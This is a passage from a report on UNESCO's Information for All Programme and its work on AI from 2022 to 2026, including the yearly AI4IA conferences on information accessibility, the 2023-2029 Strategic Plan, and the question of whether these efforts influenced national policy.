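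The first of these conferences was a "brainstorming" in Brussels on 20 April 2022. Green (2022), in *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, called it the group's inaugural conference, spoke about individual liberties and identified human rights as the Recommendation's key principle. Xianhong Hu of UNESCO applied the ROAM principles to AI, and Verhulst discussed carrying out the Recommendation locally. The group's page has slides from four speakers at the meeting, but none from Gordon.

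The next meeting, a three-hour online workshop on 29 September 2022, focused on South and South-East Asia. The University of Hyderabad ran it with the group and a network on AI ethics. In its concept note, the University of Hyderabad (2022) asked how the Recommendation could apply to a region where social differences already determine who is included, both in technology and in other areas. Poullet opened the meeting, and the programme, *Regional Workshop (South and South-East Asia)* (2022), included talks on plurality and on reducing bias in AI systems.

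Poullet had become blunter about enforcement by October 2023, when the group held a session on generative AI at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. He told the panel that UNESCO had clearly set out the ethical values and that people broadly agreed on them, but that the problem was "how to enforce these ethical values". In the session's conclusions, published in IGF's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023), the organisers called for mandatory procedures for monitoring AI systems and for public regulation to impose open data and common standards.

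The speakers disagreed on how far the law should go. Changfeng Chen of Tsinghua University favoured cautious regulation and thought a moratorium would be drastic and unlikely to work for long. Verhulst feared that a ban would strengthen the companies already ahead, and pointed to American states and cities that were writing their own rules. A man from Finland objected that people could already run language models on their own laptops and would soon be building them, so no government could regulate every developer. He thought governments could still regulate commercial and official use, which would cover the ministry's tuberculosis software.

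Poullet also asked what to do about languages that are scarce in training data. Siva Prasad Rambhatla, who had organised the Hyderabad workshop, proposed building databases of local knowledge. Poullet doubted this would be enough, because large models need enormous amounts of data. Rambhatla answered that documenting local knowledge was how to begin. Dawit Bekele, another panellist, said that societies should choose how they use generative AI, and that big companies should help poor countries pay for the expertise to do so.

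Bekele's point was similar to the one Gordon had made in Montréal. The organisers had listed Gordon among the eight speakers in Kyoto, but neither their report nor the IGF's captioned transcript records any contribution from her.

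## The yearly conference on AI and access to information, and the plan for 2023 to 2029

IFAP's most regular work on AI has come from its working group on information accessibility. The group's chair, Cordel Green, heads the Broadcasting Commission of Jamaica and joined Gordon in the Bureau in March 2020. Every year on 28 September, the group runs an online conference called Artificial Intelligence for Information Accessibility (AI4IA).

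The date is the International Day for Universal Access to Information, which UNESCO's General Conference created in 2015 and the UN General Assembly adopted in October 2019. In September 2020, on the first such day after the UN adopted it, the accessibility group held a global online event on inclusive AI, according to ITU's *WSIS Action Lines*. UNESCO had held about 100 events for the day since 2016, so governments and campaigners already knew the occasion when the group added this new subject.

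Campaigners for the right to information have mostly wanted laws that let citizens see government records. Saadia Sanchez-Vegas of UNESCO's Caribbean office told the 2021 conference that the number of countries with such a law had risen from 12 in 1991 to 126 by 2019. But someone with a legal right to a document may be unable to use it, because it is in a language they can't read or in a format that a blind person's software can't read. AI can help with both problems, though it can also make information harder to find when a platform uses it to decide which posts people see.

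Most of the talks are recordings that people can watch at any time. Green said in 2021 that this allowed wider participation. The organisers put the talks on Gather.Town, a site that looks like a simple video game, and volunteers helped visitors who found it confusing. The organisers also captioned the recordings, and in 2021 they had an interpreter for international sign language.

### Speakers and advice, 2021 to 2023

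More than 73 people presented at the 2021 conference, according to UNESCO IFAP's *AI4IA Conference Report 2021* (2021). They included Golestan Sally Radwan, who advised Egypt's communications minister on AI, and Yves Poullet of the ethics group, who argued for regulating digital platforms. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, explained the draft of UNESCO's AI Recommendation two months before governments adopted it. The 2022 conference had just over 40 experts, and the 2023 conference had more than 75 presenters.

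Speakers described many uses of AI. In 2022 Dilip Ramesh presented Annie, a device that uses AI to teach Braille through games. Rahul Kushwah showed how mapping software could find areas with too few schools, and Webster Gumindoga of the University of Zimbabwe wanted to combine AI with satellite data to predict floods. Erik Langner's proposal, one of the more practical, barely needed AI. He suggested using broadcast frequencies to send material to homes without broadband, as UNESCO IFAP's *AI4IA Conference Report 2022* (2022) describes.

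Jacob Jaremko, a radiologist at the University of Alberta, told the 2023 conference that AI in hand-held ultrasound devices could bring expert knowledge to places without specialists. He also said that developers needed data from a balanced range of patients, and that it was unclear who would be liable for the software's mistakes. A health ministry like those Gordon had worried about in Montréal would want answers on both points before buying the devices.

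Other speakers focused on the risks. Arthur Bezerra, a Brazilian researcher, argued in 2021 that exempting some websites from data charges does not solve unequal access, because people who can open only those sites cannot check what they read there. He also accused big technology companies of encouraging dependence on their products. A year later Monica Desai, who was in charge of connectivity and access policy at one such company, Meta, also treated cost as a barrier, telling the conference that affordable internet was "foundational to access".

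Desai wanted developers to receive technical recommendations for making applications accessible, and companies to consult organisations of people with disabilities, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Promoting AI for e-Governance, access to information*. Daniel Linna, an American law lecturer, asked for proper ways to evaluate AI that offers legal help. In 2023 Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics wanted designers and policymakers to consider children's rights from the start, but opposed banning tools such as ChatGPT before anyone had explored what children could learn from them.

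The advice to governments was often vaguer. In 2021 Martiale Zebaze Kana of UNESCO's southern African office recommended that African states strengthen their policies for financing AI, "streamline" their regulations and improve their ability to govern the technology. "Streamline" could mean either one clear set of rules or fewer rules.

All of this advice came from individuals, and UNESCO IFAP's *Artificial Intelligence for Information Accessibility (AI4IA) Conference Report 2023* (2023) includes a disclaimer that the speakers' views should not be attributed to UNESCO or the working group. The participants at Khanty-Mansiysk, by contrast, had agreed on a common text. The advantage of the AI4IA approach is that speakers don't have to weaken a recommendation to get 40 delegations to accept it.

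Gordon chaired IFAP during the first three conferences but gave none of the opening addresses in 2021 or 2023. Green welcomed participants both times, alongside officials from UNESCO's Caribbean and southern African offices. The Guardian Nigeria's article on the 2022 conference quotes Green and Marielza Oliveira, the UNESCO official who served as IFAP's secretary, but does not mention Gordon. Gordon may well have supported the project in the Bureau, but Green led it publicly. His group organised the conference with the University of Alberta, an Indian research centre and his own Broadcasting Commission.

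### Translation and content moderation

The best example of AI widening access was BHASHINI, an Indian system that Ashok Jhunjhunwala of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras demonstrated in 2023. It converts speech to text and text to speech, and translates between languages. Jhunjhunwala pointed out that mainly well-off and highly educated people in India speak English, and that people from different states often cannot understand each other.

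Suppose a farmer who speaks only Odia wants to know how to claim on her crop insurance, and the government's website is in English. She asks her question aloud. Software writes it down, translates it into English, finds the relevant page, translates the answer into Odia and reads it to her, so she can get the answer without knowing English or being able to read.

Mistakes accumulate across the three steps. If the speech recognition and the two translations are each right 95% of the time, all three will be right in about 86% of cases. At 80% per step, which might be the figure for a language with few recordings to learn from, the farmer will get a sound answer only about half the time. That may still be better than no answer, unless the software gets the deadline wrong and she loses her claim.

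The conference report describes BHASHINI as working in "every language", which is surely an overstatement, since India has hundreds. In 2020 UNESCO reported a more modest effort of its own, using AI to improve tools such as spell-checkers, speech recognition and machine translation for six languages with few digital resources, spoken in 22 countries.

In her 2023 keynote speech, Dana Morris-Dixon, the Jamaican minister responsible for skills and digital transformation, warned that AI could restrict access to information. She said automated content moderation, in which software tries to find and remove harmful posts, could censor people by accident or let someone manipulate the flow of information.

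Suppose a hurricane hits Jamaica and people write 20,000 useful posts about which roads are flooded, half in standard English and half in Jamaican Patois. A platform's filter, trained mostly on standard English, mistakes unfamiliar words for abuse, so it wrongly deletes 8% of the Patois posts (800) but only 1% of the English ones (100). The company could truthfully announce that the filter had left more than 95% of useful posts alone, even though it was eight times as likely to delete a useful post if it was in Patois.

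The right of appeal in UNESCO's AI Recommendation would help the person who wrote the post, but a driver who never saw it doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and the road may be dry by the time the platform restores the post. Morris-Dixon wanted to balance free expression with limits on harmful content, rather than end moderation. She also praised AI for translating material and helping people with disabilities.

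Software trained on too little data in a language could fail both the farmer and the driver. J. Prabhakar Rao, a member of IFAP's Bureau, argued in 2022 for building language tools for indigenous languages together with the communities that speak them. A government could also require separate error rates for each language before relying on a translation system, and ask platforms for the same figures, because an average over all users would hide failures in particular languages.

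### The Strategic Plan

IFAP's Council began work on a new strategy just before the first AI4IA event. The Council met online from 22 to 25 September 2020, according to IFACCA, when Gordon was six months into her second term as chair.

The work took almost three years. The Council held its next regular session in Paris and online on 21 and 22 June 2023, according to UNECA's *12th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme* (2023). It very probably adopted the Strategic Plan for 2023 to 2029 at that session, since UNESCO published the plan that year and the 13th session was not held until April 2025. Gordon was probably still chair when the June session opened, though it is unclear how much of the plan was her work.

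The plan kept all six of IFAP's priorities, from information for development to multilingualism, as the list in the International Publishers Association's *IPA Vice President at 13th UNESCO IFAP Council* shows, and did not add AI as a seventh. In the conclusion of the plan, UNESCO's *Information For All Programme (IFAP)* (2023), the drafters promised more cooperation on the six priorities and a "strong orientation" towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

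At AI4IA that September, Oliveira said the plan aimed to strengthen universal access to information and protect human rights "in the context of AI and sustainable development". Her example was a project to make the archives of a community radio station in Jamaica accessible. IFAP could have run much the same project in 2001, when preservation and accessibility were already among its concerns.

The plan seems to treat AI as a condition under which IFAP pursues its old aims, rather than as a separate priority. This lets the ethics, accessibility and multilingualism groups continue working on AI without a new mandate, but none is required to. A separate priority would probably have come with a working group and a chair whom governments could ask for results.

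### IFAP's work on AI after Gordon

After Gordon, Pablo Medina Jimenez and then Salih Abdullah chaired IFAP. The working groups continued much as before. On 30 May 2024 the ethics and accessibility groups took part in a 45-minute IFAP workshop on AI accessibility at a UN forum on the information society, according to ITU's *Agenda and Programme*.

IFAP's secretariat also started a series of issue briefs to help governments write information policies. One is about quantum technology. Another, UNESCO's *Global Challenges for Information Accessibility* (2025), grew out of the accessibility group's discussions. It sets out eight principles: universal design, meaningful connectivity, inclusivity, transparency, information integrity, legal conformity, efficiency and flexibility. Its lead author, the consultant Andrea Millwood Hargrave, had presented an earlier version with seven principles at AI4IA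 in 2022. Green and Desai, who had left Meta by then, were among her co-authors.

This is the clearest case of something said at the conference becoming advice for governments. The brief illustrates each principle with policies that its authors consider good practice, such as a Colombian programme that has given rural schools more than 2.6 million computers since 2010. They wrote that they also wanted to encourage people to share lessons from failed policies. Including a few failures in the brief would have helped a ministry with a small budget, since it can't judge from the number of computers delivered whether the pupils learned anything.

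The sixth AI4IA conference, in September 2025, had over 60 speakers and several regional satellite events. Maria Dolores Souza Meyerholz and Erin Klazar, who compiled the *AI4IA Conference Report 2025* (2025), counted eight of these events, while Green counted nine. The Jamaican event was for older people. At the Indian one, a 13-year-old was due to perform a piece of music, alternating with an AI system, according to The Gleaner (2025). Green said that AI's future could not be "left to chance or a select few", as quoted in Jamaica Observer's *6th annual Global AI4IA conference scheduled for Sunday* (2025). The satellite events were a sensible way of acting on this, because a pensioner in Kingston is more likely to attend a local meeting than to watch 60 recorded talks.

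Mohamed Abdalla, a speaker in 2025, warned that financial and professional ties to big technology companies undermine the independence of AI ethics researchers, and he wanted stronger disclosure rules. His warning also applies to AI4IA, since Facebook was in the accessibility pavilion at the 2021 conference and a Meta executive spoke the following year. The organisers did at least name the speakers' employers in their reports.

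IFAP's governing bodies meet much less often than the conference does. Between September 2020 and September 2026, the accessibility group held seven conferences, while the Council held three regular sessions. The Bureau had met 28 times by February 2018 and scheduled its 35th meeting for June 2026, an average of less than one meeting a year. The chair therefore had few chances to keep AI on the agenda through the Bureau, and much of the continuity came from Green's group.

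On 20 May 2026, in its 25th anniversary year, IFAP held an orientation meeting. Digital Watch's *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* (2026) reported that more than 80 delegates took part. Abdullah said he wanted IFAP to have a stronger role as a place for policy dialogue and setting standards. The main practical news was a Manual of Operations, which the Council had endorsed at its 13th session. UNESCO hopes the manual will revive IFAP's national committees and help them turn the programme's aims into national policy. UNESCO was also still encouraging governments to set up such committees.

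### Attendance and national policy

The seventh AI4IA conference took place on 28 September 2026. It lasted three hours and drew 485 unique viewers and attendees from 105 countries and territories, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Whose AI future?* (2026). That is a wide reach for a small working group, though it averages fewer than five people per country or territory. The total combines viewers with attendees and doesn't show how many stayed for the discussion or had the power to change laws or budgets.

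There seems to be no published evidence that AI4IA changed national policy, such as a minister citing it as a reason for a decision or officials altering a draft law after hearing a speaker. The closest case is Jamaica's AI task force, which was to study AI's advantages and disadvantages and consider whether existing laws needed to change. Morris-Dixon told the 2023 conference about it, but the government had already formed it by then, and she did not say that earlier conferences had prompted it. Green may have had some influence, but as the head of a Jamaican regulator he had more direct ways of reaching the government than an online conference.

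In 2025 the participants discussed a Danish proposal to use copyright law to protect people from realistic deepfakes. It would restrict sharing such deepfakes but not making them, with exceptions for satire and parody. Here, too, the conference discussed a policy that had already been proposed. The bill later stalled when Denmark's parliament was dissolved.

By 2024, 139 UN member states had access-to-information laws, including Zambia, which passed one in 2023. These laws are close to IFAP's purpose, but most were passed before the first AI4IA conference, and UNESCO has long helped governments draft them through other programmes. UNESCO's monitoring also suggests that the laws work best where a dedicated institution oversees them, so passing a law is only part of improving access.

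The accessibility brief contains one good example of influence that can be traced through named documents and decisions at each step. Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre, found that only 22% of Brazilians had meaningful connectivity in 2023, although 84% used the internet. Its measure covered the quality, cost and circumstances of people's access. The findings contributed to guidelines on measuring connectivity, which the centre prepared with ITU and Brazil's communications ministry. All the G20 members endorsed the guidelines.
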